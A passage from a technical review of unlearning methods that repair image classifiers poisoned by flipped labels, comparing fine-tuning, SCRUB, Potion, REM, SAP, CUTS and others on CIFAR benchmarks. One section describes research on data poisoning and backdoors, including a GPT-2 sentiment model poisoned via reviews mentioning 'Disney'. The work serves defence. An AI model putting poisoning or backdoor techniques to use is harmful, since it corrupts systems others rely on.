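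At a symmetric rate of 80%, the advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10 and reversed on CIFAR-100, probably because random labels then make up four fifths of the data that relabelling trains on. MUNBa stood out only at this rate, reaching 79.73% on CIFAR-10, about three points above fine-tuning.

In the test with 50% image-dependent errors on CIFAR-100, random relabelling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10. It was faster mostly because it ran for ten epochs instead of 200.

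None of these 50% tests repeats the harder experiment in which Hoang and colleagues flipped half the labels between paired classes.

Santana and Cordeiro also varied the share of wrong labels the defender had found from 25% to 100%, using symmetric flips and three of the methods (fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa). Accuracy rose steadily with the share found, and even a partial list clearly improved on the original model. They did not test lists that mistakenly included correctly labelled images.

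### When removing the bad samples hurts

In one set of tests, the original model beat the retraining baseline. Santana and Cordeiro replaced some CIFAR-10 training images with CIFAR-100 images and assigned the new images arbitrary CIFAR-10 labels. Researchers call this open-set noise because the true class of each new image is not one of CIFAR-10's ten.

| Training set | Original model | Retraining without the bad samples |
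|---|---|---|
| 30% foreign images | 95.11% | 93.77% |
| 60% foreign images | 95.11% | 90.98% |
| 30% foreign images and 30% symmetric flips | 89.34% | 75.64% |

Foreign images with random labels don't contradict the labels on cats and dogs. The network may still learn useful shapes and textures from them, so removing them leaves it less to learn from. Gradient ascent was the best unlearning method when all the bad samples were foreign images, apparently because it changed the network least.

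The size of the effect is doubtful, though. Retraining in the last two rows uses about the same amount of data, roughly 20,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, but the results differ by 15 points. The original model also scored exactly the same with 30% and 60% of its images replaced, which is strange. The general idea is plausible and fits the TinyImageNet results, where PGU scored higher than retraining when half the labels were wrong. But the figures in the table need replication before anyone relies on them.

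Unlike a foreign image, a flipped cat image has a correct label among the options. Its wrong label contradicts the labels on other cats, so leaving it alone is rarely the best choice. When Santana and Cordeiro combined foreign images with symmetric flips, random relabelling and SalUn reached about 89%, well above retraining but no better than the original model.

### A negative result about other kinds of poisoning

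Pawelczyk and colleagues gave eight unlearning methods a complete list of the poisoned samples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. They concluded that none of the methods could remove the effects of every attack. *Position* (2026), an argument that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, cites this work as evidence that unlearning often fails to remove behaviour caused by poisoning, including lower accuracy. Most of the attacks Pawelczyk and colleagues tested did not change labels, so this finding may not apply to flipped labels.

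All three attacks on images altered the pixels of 1.5% to 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. One made the network misclassify particular test images. Another added faint random noise that left a statistical trace in the trained model. Fine-tuning did not remove this trace, which is a failure for privacy. The fine-tuned network was as accurate as a retrained one, but the noise had not noticeably affected accuracy in the first place.

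The third attack was meant to lower accuracy on all images, as label-flip attacks often are. The table gives test accuracy after ten epochs of unlearning, averaged over eight runs, with the recovery fraction in brackets. The retraining baseline was 89.24%.

| Images altered | Poisoned | Fine-tuning | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67% | 87.71% (0.80) | 85.48% (0.50) |
| 1,000 | 77.20% | 87.57% (0.86) | 85.45% (0.69) |
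| 1,250 | 69.62% | 86.69% (0.87) | 84.15% (0.74) |

Fine-tuning undid at least 80% of the damage, and Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that it worked in this case. They write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, but that does not match their figures. Further training of only the last three layers made the network less accurate, so repairing it required changing the earlier layers too.

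The only attack that changed labels was on a language model. Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after flipping the labels of the 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney". No unlearning method they tested removed the effect on test reviews with that word. One passage of the paper instead says that "Disney" replaced the label, so this may not have been an ordinary label flip.

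Even if it was, it differs from a cat–dog flip in what the retain set contains. If every training review that mentions Disney has a wrong label, the retain set contains no such reviews, so fine-tuning on it cannot teach the model how to judge them. A cat–dog flip at a rate of 50% still leaves 2,500 cats and 2,500 dogs with correct labels. Flipping the label of every black cat would be a closer equivalent.

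Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed two explanations for the failures and tested them on linear models. The first is that poisoned samples move the parameters much further than the same number of ordinary samples would, so a short repair can't undo the change. This could apply to label flips too, since the parameters of a network trained on thousands of them must move far to recover. The second is that the poison moves the parameters in directions that training on clean data hardly affects.

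The second explanation probably does not apply to random label flips. An image with heavily altered pixels can move the weights in a direction that no clean image shares, so clean images cannot reverse its effect. A mislabelled cat image is otherwise normal, so correctly labelled cat images push the weights in roughly the opposite direction. This overlap between poisoned and clean gradients complicates gradient projection for paired flips, but it should help fine-tuning.

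### How much the more elaborate methods add

A defender who has a complete list of the flipped samples and still has the rest of the training data should start with fine-tuning. It recovered 88% of the lost accuracy in the test with cat–dog flips, and it has no settings beyond those of ordinary training. Random relabelling is a reasonable second attempt when around half the labels are wrong, and it needs only one extra step.

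The case for SCRUB, ℓ1-sparsity and SalUn is weaker than their good results in *MUBox* suggest. All three train on the retain set, which may account for most of their success, and *MUBox* did not include plain fine-tuning for comparison. Santana and Cordeiro compared SalUn directly with random relabelling and found that the two were nearly always within a point of each other, and that SalUn took longer.

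The length of fine-tuning seems to matter. Warnecke and colleagues fine-tuned for a single epoch on corrected labels and found the repair inadequate at 10,000 flips. Santana and Cordeiro had about the same number of wrong labels and did not use the correct ones, but they trained for ten epochs and recovered most of the loss. The networks and flip patterns also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

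There is more reason to use methods such as PGU when the defender no longer has the training images, because fine-tuning is then impossible. PGU may also work better than fine-tuning when half the labels in every pair of classes are wrong, but neither *MUBox* nor *Forget or Fine-tune?* tested paired flips at that rate.

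## Recovery when only some of the flipped samples are known

Most of the experiments above gave the defender a complete list of the wrong labels, which few real defenders would have. Goel and colleagues tested repair with partial lists. In their scenario, a developer carefully checks a random part of the training data, so the flips found are a random sample of all the flips, and the identified fraction α is roughly the share of the data checked. Reaching α = 0.8 for the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 would require checking about 8,000 images.

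An automatic detector would probably produce a less representative list, since it would find the obvious errors and miss flips on ambiguous images. It would also flag some correctly labelled images, a complication that Goel and colleagues leave for later work.

### What an incomplete list leaves behind

If an attacker flips 5,000 of the 10,000 cat and dog labels and the defender finds 80% of the flips, deleting those 4,000 images leaves 1,000 flips among 6,000 images, a flip rate of 16.7%. In general, deleting a fraction α of the flipped samples reduces the flip rate from ρ to ρ(1 − α)/(1 − ρα).

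A network retrained on these 6,000 images would still learn from the 1,000 remaining wrong labels, so a good repair method should do better than retraining.

The table estimates how much harm the remaining flips might do. It uses the imaginary learner that takes the majority of three labels from similar images. That learner's accuracies were close to those measured for Hoang and colleagues' poisoned networks.

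| α | Flips left after deletion | Flip rate | Estimated share of clean accuracy | Flip rate if the defender relabels instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4,000 of 9,000 | 44.4% | 58% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2,500 of 7,500 | 33.3% | 74% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1,000 of 6,000 | 16.7% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 500 of 5,500 | 9.1% | 98% | 5% |
| 1 | 0 of 5,000 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

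A model that always followed the most common label would recover with far fewer of the flipped samples known, because unlearning even a few would leave more correct labels than flipped ones.

Relabelling the identified images works better than deleting them, because it adds correct labels as well as removing wrong ones. Goel and colleagues do not use relabelling in their methods, because they assume that the defender doesn't know the type of attack and often cannot get correct labels. A defender who recognised a paired flip could still relabel the images.

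### The Interclass Confusion test

The Interclass Confusion test gives half of the training samples in each of two classes the other class's label. Goel and colleagues flipped 5,000 labels between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, and 500 between maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100. They trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the larger WideResNet-28x10 on CIFAR-100. They then gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the flipped samples, in steps of 10%, and repeated the experiments with three random seeds.

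They measured two accuracies on test images with correct labels. Corrected accuracy is measured on the affected classes and shows how well the network tells cats from dogs after the repair. Retain accuracy shows whether the repair has made the network worse at recognising the other classes. They suggest comparing methods by the smallest α at which corrected accuracy reaches a fixed share, such as 90%, of what retraining achieves with a complete list. The three-label learner would reach that share at about α = 0.76 if the defender deleted the identified images and at about 0.61 if the defender relabelled them.

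The table summarises the results on the cat–dog flip. The changes in accuracy elsewhere are averages over all values of α, and the times are averages for each method. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget set and the original network on everything else.

| Method | Accuracy on cats and dogs | Change in accuracy elsewhere, points | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
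| Retraining | Improved steadily as α rose | +0.44 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning | Improved with α, more than SCRUB | +0.79 | 10.5 |
| SCRUB | Improved gradually with α | −3.27 | 16.9 |
| Bad Teacher | Poor | +0.23 | 33.2 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | No better than the poisoned network | −1.63 | 1.8 |

No method repaired the confusion well while a fifth or more of the flips remained unidentified. But retraining gave steadily better results as more flips were identified, so a defender with a partial list benefits somewhat from each extra flip found. *Forget or Fine-tune?* reported the same steady improvement with partial lists of symmetric flips.

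Goel and colleagues also ran smaller attacks. When they flipped the labels of 500 images, 5% of the cats and dogs, the attack had no clear effect on predictions for unseen images, but the network still predicted the wrong labels for training images from those classes.

Choosing a method's settings is harder with a partial list, because the validation data may contain undetected flips and the defender may not know the true labels of the flips already found. Goel and colleagues used a score that gives equal weight to overall validation accuracy and to the share of identified samples whose predicted class changed. On a cat image, a change from "dog" to "truck" raises the second part of this score as much as a change from "dog" to "cat", so a method can score well by changing predictions without correcting them.

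### Why retraining fails on backdoors

Retraining gave very different results against a backdoor attack. Goel and colleagues put a small white patch on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the set, and relabelled them all as class zero. Retraining did not improve results on test images with the patch until the defender had found at least 80% of the poisoned images.

The difference comes from how the defender's deletions affect the balance of labels. Deleting flipped cats leaves correctly labelled cats in the majority, and that majority grows as α rises. With the backdoor, every training image that carries the patch is labelled "class zero". If the defender deletes 400 of them, the other 100 still have that label, and no image in the retain set pairs the patch with a different label. Those 100 images are apparently enough for the network to learn the association again.

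Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, describe this difference as one of regularity, meaning how much the bad samples have in common. Backdoors are highly regular because all the poisoned images share a trigger and a label. Random label errors have low regularity because they have no common pattern, and a network that learns one of them seldom makes the same mistake on other images. Schoepf and colleagues place the Interclass Confusion test between these two because its flipped cats share a wrong label and look alike, but also look like the cats with correct labels.

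### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening was the only method that removed the backdoor using a small sample of the poisoned images. Identifying 10% of them was enough to restore accuracy on images with the patch. On the cat–dog flip, the method did no better than the poisoned network at any α or setting tried.

The method uses the Fisher information to estimate how important each weight is to the forget set and to the training data as a whole. For a single weight, the Fisher information is roughly the average squared gradient of the loss. If a weight's importance to the forget set exceeds its importance to the training data as a whole by more than a chosen factor, the method shrinks the weight in proportion to the excess.

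Suppose the threshold is 10 and the dampening constant is 1. A weight that matters 5 times as much to the forget set as to the training data stays the same. One that matters 50 times as much shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, and one that matters 800 times as much shrinks to almost zero. Because the method never trains on the retain set, the model cannot relearn the attack from poisoned images the defender missed. These images still count toward the estimate of general importance, but there are usually too few to affect the average much.

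Goel and colleagues suspected that the backdoor depended on a few weights while the cat–dog confusion was spread over many. They plotted the ratio of the two importances for every weight. A few weights had ratios of around 800 with the backdoor, while the highest ratio with the label flip was below 200.

This fits the explanation but does not prove it, although Goel and colleagues claim it does. A ratio of nearly 200 is still large, and the plots don't show that the weights with the highest ratios caused the backdoor. If the plots come from the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the backdoor also involved a tenth as many images, and averages over fewer images tend to produce more extreme ratios. The explanation is still plausible, because mislabelled cats have much the same features as other cats. Few weights can therefore be important only to the mislabelled ones, and shrinking the shared weights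 damages the network's recognition of all cats.

Even when the method removed the backdoor, it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100.

### The two-class medical test

Goel and colleagues also used PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue. The network classifies each image by whether it contains metastatic cancer, so there are only two classes.

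SCRUB, which trains the network to move away from its original output on the forget set, did poorly against the CIFAR backdoor when only a few of the poisoned samples were known. On PCam it worked well even when the defender had found only a small part of the poisoned data, because PCam has two classes and moving away from the wrong one could lead only to the right one. Selective Synaptic Dampening again worked with few known samples, while retraining, fine-tuning and Bad Teacher needed most of the poisoned images to be identified.

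The attack on PCam was a backdoor, so the test doesn't show that SCRUB can undo label flipping when only some of the flipped samples are known. With a backdoor, correcting a few images can train the network to ignore the trigger in every other image that has it. Flipped tissue images share no such trigger. Correcting some of them would help with similar images, but SCRUB also trains on the retain set, where the undetected flips would keep reinforcing the wrong labels.

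### Potion

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) made Selective Synaptic Dampening less destructive in two ways. First, it changed the estimate of importance to produce fewer extreme values, because a weight whose general importance is wrongly estimated as almost zero will appear to matter only for the forget set. Second, instead of searching for settings, it starts with a very mild change and gradually strengthens it until the network's agreement with the wrong labels on the identified samples has fallen to a fifth of its original level.

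In Goel and colleagues' backdoor tests, Potion restored an average of 93.7% of the accuracy on triggered images that retraining with a complete list of poisoned images would have given. The original method restored 83.4%, and retraining with the partial lists restored 40.7%. Potion lost an average of 1.4 points of accuracy on other images, compared with 5.7 for the original method. Given only one poisoned image, Potion still restored 68%.

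All these attacks used triggers. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues later tested Potion on label errors and found that it damaged the network beyond recovery. Potion relies on the harm being concentrated in a small group of weights. If there is no such group, its stopping rule makes it keep shrinking useful weights until the network stops predicting the wrong labels.

Potion can also fail on large backdoor attacks. In *Subtract the Corruption*, it kept 95.3% accuracy on clean images when 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned, but only 18.2% when 10% were.

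### Redirection for Erasing Memory

Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) is an attempt to handle both backdoors and label errors. It accepts that the retain set contains undetected errors and tries to make the network store them somewhere it can later discard:

1. Add new, randomly initialised channels to the trained network.
2. Train the original part away from the wrong labels of the identified samples, until it predicts fewer than 20% of them. REM uses a variant of gradient ascent that is less likely to ruin the network.
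3. Train the enlarged network on all the data, including the identified samples with their wrong labels. Each ordinary image uses the whole original part and its own random selection of the new channels, while all the identified samples share one selection. At the same time, continue to train the original part away from the identified wrong labels.
4. Remove the new channels.

The network can easily use the shared channels to learn whatever the identified samples have in common, such as a trigger. It can learn an undetected random error in the channels assigned to the mislabeled image. Removing the new channels should then remove both kinds of error, while the original part of the network keeps what it learned from the correct labels.

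Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on random label errors, the cat–dog confusion and a backdoor, with 1,000 bad samples in each case and α from 0.1 to 1. The next table gives their averages for a 9-layer ResNet at half its usual capacity on CIFAR-10. The middle column is the share of bad training samples for which the repaired network predicts the true label.

| Method | Bad training samples corrected | Accuracy on clean test images |
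|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Gradient ascent beat retraining because it does not use the contaminated retain set. But these averages cover all three attacks, so a method can fail on one and still average well. Gradient ascent did much better on the backdoor than on the label errors. Schoepf and colleagues report that REM did not fail in this way on any of the three.

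When half of the random label errors were identified, REM corrected between 75% and 77% of the mislabelled samples in three runs and kept test accuracy at about 89%. A retrained network that memorised the unidentified half would correct only about 45%, so REM must have corrected many errors that had not been identified.

The confusion test here was much milder than the original one. Swapping 1,000 labels affects 10% of the cats and dogs instead of half, and the correction score covers only images from the training set. At a flip rate of 10%, a large majority of labels are correct, and REM mainly has to undo the memorisation of individual wrong ones. At 50%, the original network has no majority of correct labels to learn from. REM may still help at that rate, but this experiment doesn't test it.

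Network size also affected the results. At full capacity, REM corrected 65% of the bad samples and retraining corrected 44%, probably because a larger network can memorise more wrong labels. REM took about 11% of the original training time.

### RELOAD

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, developed RELOAD, a method for organisations that want to delete personal data before they unlearn it. The developer saves the gradient of the loss on the whole training set when training ends. The developer can later subtract the gradient on the retain set to get the gradient on the forget set, even if the forget set has been deleted.

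RELOAD takes one step that increases the loss on the forget set, resets some of the weights to random values and fine-tunes the network on the retain set. It resets the weights where the forget set's gradient is smallest relative to that of the full training set, on the theory that these weights already fit the forget set well. Selective Synaptic Dampening is based on the opposite assumption, that a large gradient is the sign of an important weight.

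Newatia and colleagues ran the Interclass Confusion test on CIFAR-10 with 500, 2,500 and 5,000 flips, so their largest attack matches the original half-and-half swap. They report that RELOAD corrected the affected classes better than the older methods at low α, including 0.1. RELOAD took 14% to 40% as long as retraining. Average accuracy elsewhere fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.5 to 5.2 points on CIFAR-100.

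The result at α = 0.1 is surprising, because RELOAD finishes by training on a retain set in which 47% of the cat and dog labels are still wrong. If that training ran long enough to fit every label, the network should confuse cats and dogs about as often as a retrained one. The training may stop before the network has memorised the wrong labels, which would also help to explain the lower accuracy elsewhere. Newatia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

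Their description of the score is also somewhat unclear. They define corrected accuracy as accuracy on the affected data, but add that for label correction the ideal value is the share of unflipped labels, which is 90% in their experiments. A perfect classifier would score 90% if its predictions were compared with the poisoned labels, but Goel and colleagues compared predictions with the true labels.

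Newatia and colleagues also tested correcting the identified labels and returning those images to the retain set. This gives the network more correct information than deleting the images does, but RELOAD's accuracy elsewhere on CIFAR-100 fell by 22 to 31 points. Ordinary retraining on the same data gained about one point, so a defender who can correct the labels already found has little reason to choose RELOAD.

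## Recovery without a list of flipped samples

A defender may know that some training labels were wrong without being able to identify any of them. Scaled Activation Projection (SAP) repairs the model using training samples that probably have correct labels. In Corrective Unlearning in Task Space (CUTS), which does not use the training set, the defender deliberately mislabels new images, measures how training on them changes the model, and then changes the model in the opposite direction.

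### Scaled Activation Projection

Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, assume that a network memorises wrong labels partly through internal signals that correctly labelled images rarely produce. SAP weakens the response to those signals with a single change to the weights:

1. Calculate the poisoned network's loss on the training samples and keep the 1,000 samples with the lowest loss. Networks fit correct labels more easily than wrong ones, so most of these labels should be correct.
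2. Run the 1,000 images through the network and collect the inputs to each layer, as PGU does.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these inputs and the share v of their variance that lies along each direction.
4. Multiply the part of the layer's weights along each direction by cv/((c − 1)v + 1), where c is a number that the defender chooses.

Setting c = 30,000 worked well in most tests with artificial flips. At that value, a direction with 0.1% of the variance keeps 97% of its weight, one with 1/30,000 of the variance keeps half, and one with a millionth keeps 3%. SAP therefore leaves the strong directions almost unchanged and shrinks the very weak ones, whereas PGU freezes the strong directions and trains the network along the others.

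The first step uses the labels, but the other three use only the images. A mislabelled cat among the 1,000 samples may therefore preserve some of the signals that the network used to memorise it, but it does not teach the network the wrong label again. Kodge and colleagues did not need a clean set of labels to choose c either, because they measured accuracy on held-out data with the same rate of wrong labels.

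### What SAP recovers

The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a flip rate of 25%, averaged over three runs, with the recovery fraction in brackets. In the second row, each wrong class has its own random probability. In the third, flips occur only within two pairs, cat–dog and truck–automobile. Fine-tuning used 5,000 samples known to be correct, and SCRUB used 1,000 correct samples and 200 flipped ones.

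| Flips | Poisoned | Fine-tuning | SCRUB | SAP | Retraining baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 79.47% | 85.16% (0.44) | 83.77% (0.33) | 85.49% (0.46) | 92.45% |
| Uneven, all classes | 79.79% | 82.82% (0.23) | 83.60% (0.29) | 86.32% (0.50) | 92.75% |
| Within two pairs | 86.42% | 88.23% (0.27) | 88.00% (0.24) | 87.92% (0.22) | 93.14% |

SAP recovered about half of the lost accuracy when labels were flipped across all classes, but less than a quarter when they were flipped only within pairs of classes. One possible reason is that a network has to memorise a truck labelled "frog" by the peculiarities of that image, while a cat labelled "dog" already looks somewhat like a dog. The network could therefore store the cat–dog error in strong directions, which SAP barely changes. Kodge and colleagues did not test this explanation.

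On the paired flips, the three repair methods were within about 0.3 points of each other, less than the variation between runs. In the extended version of the paper, SCRUB reached 89.29% on these flips with five times as many known samples. A complete list helps even more, since fine-tuning with one recovered 88% of the loss in *Forget or Fine-tune?*.

SAP needs little tuning. Kodge and colleagues tried 16 values of c, compared with about 675 combinations of settings for SCRUB. They also tried fine-tuning the network on the low-loss samples, but this made it much less accurate, so these samples can't replace a retain set even though they are useful for finding directions.

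SAP also helped with accidental label errors. *Learning to Learn from Noisy Labeled Data* (2018) describes Clothing1M as a set of a million pictures from shopping websites, sorted into 14 classes with labels taken from the sellers' text. SAP raised accuracy on it from 67.48% to 69.64% for a 50-layer ResNet and from 69.12% to 71.43% for a vision transformer. The gain on Mini-WebVision, another dataset with accidental label errors, was 0.92 points.

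### Task vectors

CUTS builds on a method for editing pretrained models, which have already been trained on a large general dataset. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned such models on a task and subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. They called the difference a task vector. Adding it to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it from them makes the original model worse at the task.

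In one experiment, fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. The model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Gradient ascent on the same comments also stopped the toxic outputs, but it ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues treat wrong labels as a task of this kind. CUTS has five steps:

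1. Collect images like those the model was trained on and give them the kind of wrong labels that the defender suspects. This is the proxy set.
2. Fine-tune the poisoned model on the proxy set until it predicts nearly all the wrong labels.
3. Subtract the poisoned model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights to get a task vector τ.
4. Choose a multiple m between 0.05 and 4.
5. Set the repaired weights to θ_poisoned − mτ.

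For symmetric flips, they repeat the second and third steps on the same images with a new set of random labels, then average the two vectors.

### An example with two weights

Suppose one weight controls how well a model separates cats from dogs, another controls how well it separates trucks from ships, and the best value for both is 2. An attacker flips cat and dog labels, which leaves the weights at (0.5, 2). The defender fine-tunes the model on more mislabelled cats and dogs, and the weights move to (−0.7, 1.9). The task vector is therefore (−1.2, −0.1).

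The middle column of the table shows the result of subtracting different multiples of this vector. The last column shows what happens if learning the wrong cat and dog labels also changes the truck–ship weight substantially, so that the vector is (−1.2, 0.8).

| Multiple | Weights after subtracting (−1.2, −0.1) | Weights after subtracting (−1.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.10, 2.05) | (1.10, 1.60) |
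| 1.25 | (2.00, 2.13) | (2.00, 1.00) |
| 2 | (2.90, 2.20) | (2.90, 0.40) |

A multiple of 1.25 of the first vector repairs the cat–dog weight and hardly affects the other weight. Any multiple of the second vector large enough to repair the cat–dog weight also damages the model's ability to tell trucks from ships. CUTS therefore works best when learning the wrong labels changes little else in the model.

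### Choosing the multiple without labels

The proxy set has only wrong labels, so the defender can't use it to measure accuracy. CUTS instead checks whether the model gives similar images the same class. For each candidate multiple, it runs the proxy images through the repaired network and uses the features that enter the last layer to find each image's k nearest neighbours. It then calculates the share of those neighbours that have the same predicted class as the image. The average share over all images is the agreement score. With 1,000 proxy images and ten classes, k is 50.

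A network that called every image a cat would have perfect agreement. CUTS therefore subtracts a penalty equal to the share of required classes that the network predicts for fewer than k + 1 images. If all ten classes are required, this network scores 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while a network with 93% agreement that predicts every class often enough to avoid the penalty scores 0.93. CUTS picks the multiple with the highest score.

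This rule needs care when the flips affect only some classes. In that case, Mozafari and colleagues keep only images from those classes in the proxy set, so a correctly repaired model should predict only a few classes for them. They still report requiring all ten classes on CIFAR-10. A defender should instead require only the classes that the proxy images show.

The score also measures consistency rather than correctness. A network that labeled every cat a dog and every dog a cat would score as well as one that labeled them all correctly.

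### Results on CIFAR-10

Mozafari and colleagues set aside 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images for the proxy set and flipped labels in the rest. In the test most relevant to paired flips, they changed 40% of the labels in each affected class to one fixed wrong class, following a pattern from earlier work. According to *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), nearly all papers that test such flips on CIFAR-10 use the same pattern, which flips labels between cat and dog in both directions and flips labels in three other classes one way.

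The comparison methods used the same held-out images. SAP used them in place of low-loss training samples, and fine-tuning used them with their correct labels. The table gives test accuracy, with the recovery fraction in brackets. DINOv3 is another large pretrained image model, and the ViT had been pretrained on ImageNet.

| Network | Poisoned | SAP | Fine-tuning on correct labels | CUTS | Retraining baseline |
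|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, pretrained | 83.1% | 81.4% (−0.11) | 96.4% (0.87) | 95.5% (0.81) | 98.4% |
| DINOv3, pretrained | 83.6% | not tested | 94.5% (0.72) | 94.6% (0.73) | 98.7% |
| ViT, pretrained | 78.5% | 78.6% (0.01) | 87.9% (0.56) | 88.7% (0.60) | 95.4% |
| ResNet-18, from scratch | 74.5% | 75.0% (0.04) | 80.0% (0.39) | 79.8% (0.37) | 88.7% |

CUTS recovered 60% to 81% of the loss in the pretrained networks but only 37% in the ResNet-18. Its results were always within a point of those from fine-tuning on correct labels, and the paper has no error bars for these tests, so neither method is clearly better.

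How much accuracy a network loses also depends on its training. Mozafari and colleagues trained each network until it fitted nearly every wrong label. Their ResNet-18 lost far more accuracy than the one in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, with a similar pattern of flips at the same rate.

SAP's poor results come from a test it was not designed for. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that SAP depends on low-loss samples, which a defender cannot select without the training data. Across all their tests on networks trained from scratch, including symmetric flips and other datasets, average recovery was 26% for fine-tuning and 27% for both SAP and CUTS.

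With symmetric flips, pretraining made an even larger difference. At a 40% flip rate, CUTS raised CLIP from 76.2% to 95.5% but ResNet-18 only from 60.0% to 65.8%. At 80%, CLIP rose from 22.7% to 80.9%, while ResNet-18 gained only about three points and ended at 19.5%.

A larger proxy set brought no clear benefit. When Mozafari and colleagues set aside 10% of the images instead of 2%, CLIP's recovery at a symmetric rate of 40% fell from 87% to 85%. The task vector became more than twice as long, and CUTS used a smaller multiple of it to compensate.

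### Real errors in Clothing1M

The Clothing1M test is closer to a defender's situation because nobody knows the exact pattern of label errors. Mozafari and colleagues trained a DINOv3 classifier on the dataset until it fitted 99.89% of the labels. They then gave 1,000 validation images random wrong labels and applied CUTS. They repeated the repair four times with different images and labels.

| Repair | Test accuracy |
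|---|---|
| None | 66.42% |
| CUTS | 69.26% ± 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 correct labels | 71.64% ± 0.26 |

Fine-tuning gained 5.2 points and CUTS gained 2.8. Random labels are probably a poor imitation of the mistakes in sellers' descriptions, because sellers are more likely to confuse a jacket with a sweater than with a dress. A defender who can afford to have 1,000 pictures of clothes labelled correctly should do that instead.

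### Whether CUTS needs correct labels

Mozafari and colleagues present CUTS as a method that needs no clean data. That description is fair for symmetric flips, because the defender can assign random labels to any suitable images without looking at them. In a ten-class task, about one label in ten will be correct by chance, which should matter little.

To imitate a paired flip, however, such as by labeling a cat "dog", the defender must know that the picture shows a cat and that the attacker swapped cats with dogs. A defender who knows this can instead label the picture "cat" and fine-tune the model on it, which worked about as well in the CIFAR-10 tests. User complaints don't avoid this problem, because a user who reports that the model called their cat a dog also supplies the correct label.

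The defender could use random proxy labels anyway, but Mozafari and colleagues did not test this on paired flips. It cannot work in general at a flip rate of 50%, because the training labels no longer distinguish the two animals and random labels don't restore that information. SAP has the same problem, since low loss no longer indicates which label in the pair is correct. Kodge and colleagues tested SAP only up to a flip rate of 25%, and the CUTS experiments used class-dependent flip rates of at most 40%.

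A pretrained model may be an exception if it learned the class names before the attack. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and Mozafari and colleagues built its last layer from CLIP's representations of the class names and kept that layer fixed. Such a model could still contain information about which animal is a cat even if the poisoned labels do not.

### Why pretraining helps

The usual explanation is weight disentanglement, which *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) defined and measured. A model has this property if adding or subtracting one task's vector changes the model's output only on that task's inputs. In the two-weight example, the first vector comes close to this, and the second does not.

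Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the property arises during pretraining. They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model separately on eight tasks and added the eight task vectors to the original weights. Average accuracy on the tasks rose from 48.4% to 71.4%. When they trained the networks from random weights instead, the separate networks averaged 48.5%, but adding their task vectors gave only 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

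In a related test, Mozafari and colleagues subtracted a random vector of the same size as the CUTS correction in every layer. With 40% symmetric flips, this lowered DINOv3's accuracy only from 81.3% to 80.4%, but lowered ResNet-18's from 60.0% to 9.9%, which is no better than guessing. A task vector estimated from 1,000 images inevitably contains some changes unrelated to the flips. Pretrained networks seem to tolerate such changes, unlike networks trained from scratch.

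However, the theory does not fit label flips exactly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define weight disentanglement for tasks whose inputs do not overlap, such as recognising cars and reading digits, but correctly labelled and mislabelled cats are the same kind of picture. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that weight disentanglement holds if a model uses different features for different tasks and behaves roughly linearly during fine-tuning. The first condition is hard to meet when both tasks use pictures of cats.

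For flips to one fixed class, subtracting the CUTS task vector may instead work because it resembles training on the correct labels. Mozafari and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the weight change from fine-tuning on correct labels, where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The similarity was as low as −0.45 for these flips and about −0.1 for symmetric ones. Subtracting the vector therefore moves the weights partly in the direction that fine-tuning on correct labels would.

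Pretraining also helps ordinary fine-tuning, which recovered 87% of the loss in CLIP but 39% in ResNet-18. Much of the benefit may come from pretrained features that already separate cats from dogs, whichever method the defender uses.

A defender who still has the pretrained weights can also move the poisoned model part of the way back towards them. Test accuracy rises and then falls as the model moves back, so Mozafari and colleagues suggest choosing the point with the highest validation accuracy. This requires some labelled images but no further training.

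## Finding the flipped samples

In nearly all the recovery experiments above, the researchers knew which samples were flipped because they had flipped the labels themselves. A real defender has to find the flipped samples first, usually by looking for labels that disagree with those on similar images or with a model's predictions.

### What an imperfect detector leaves behind

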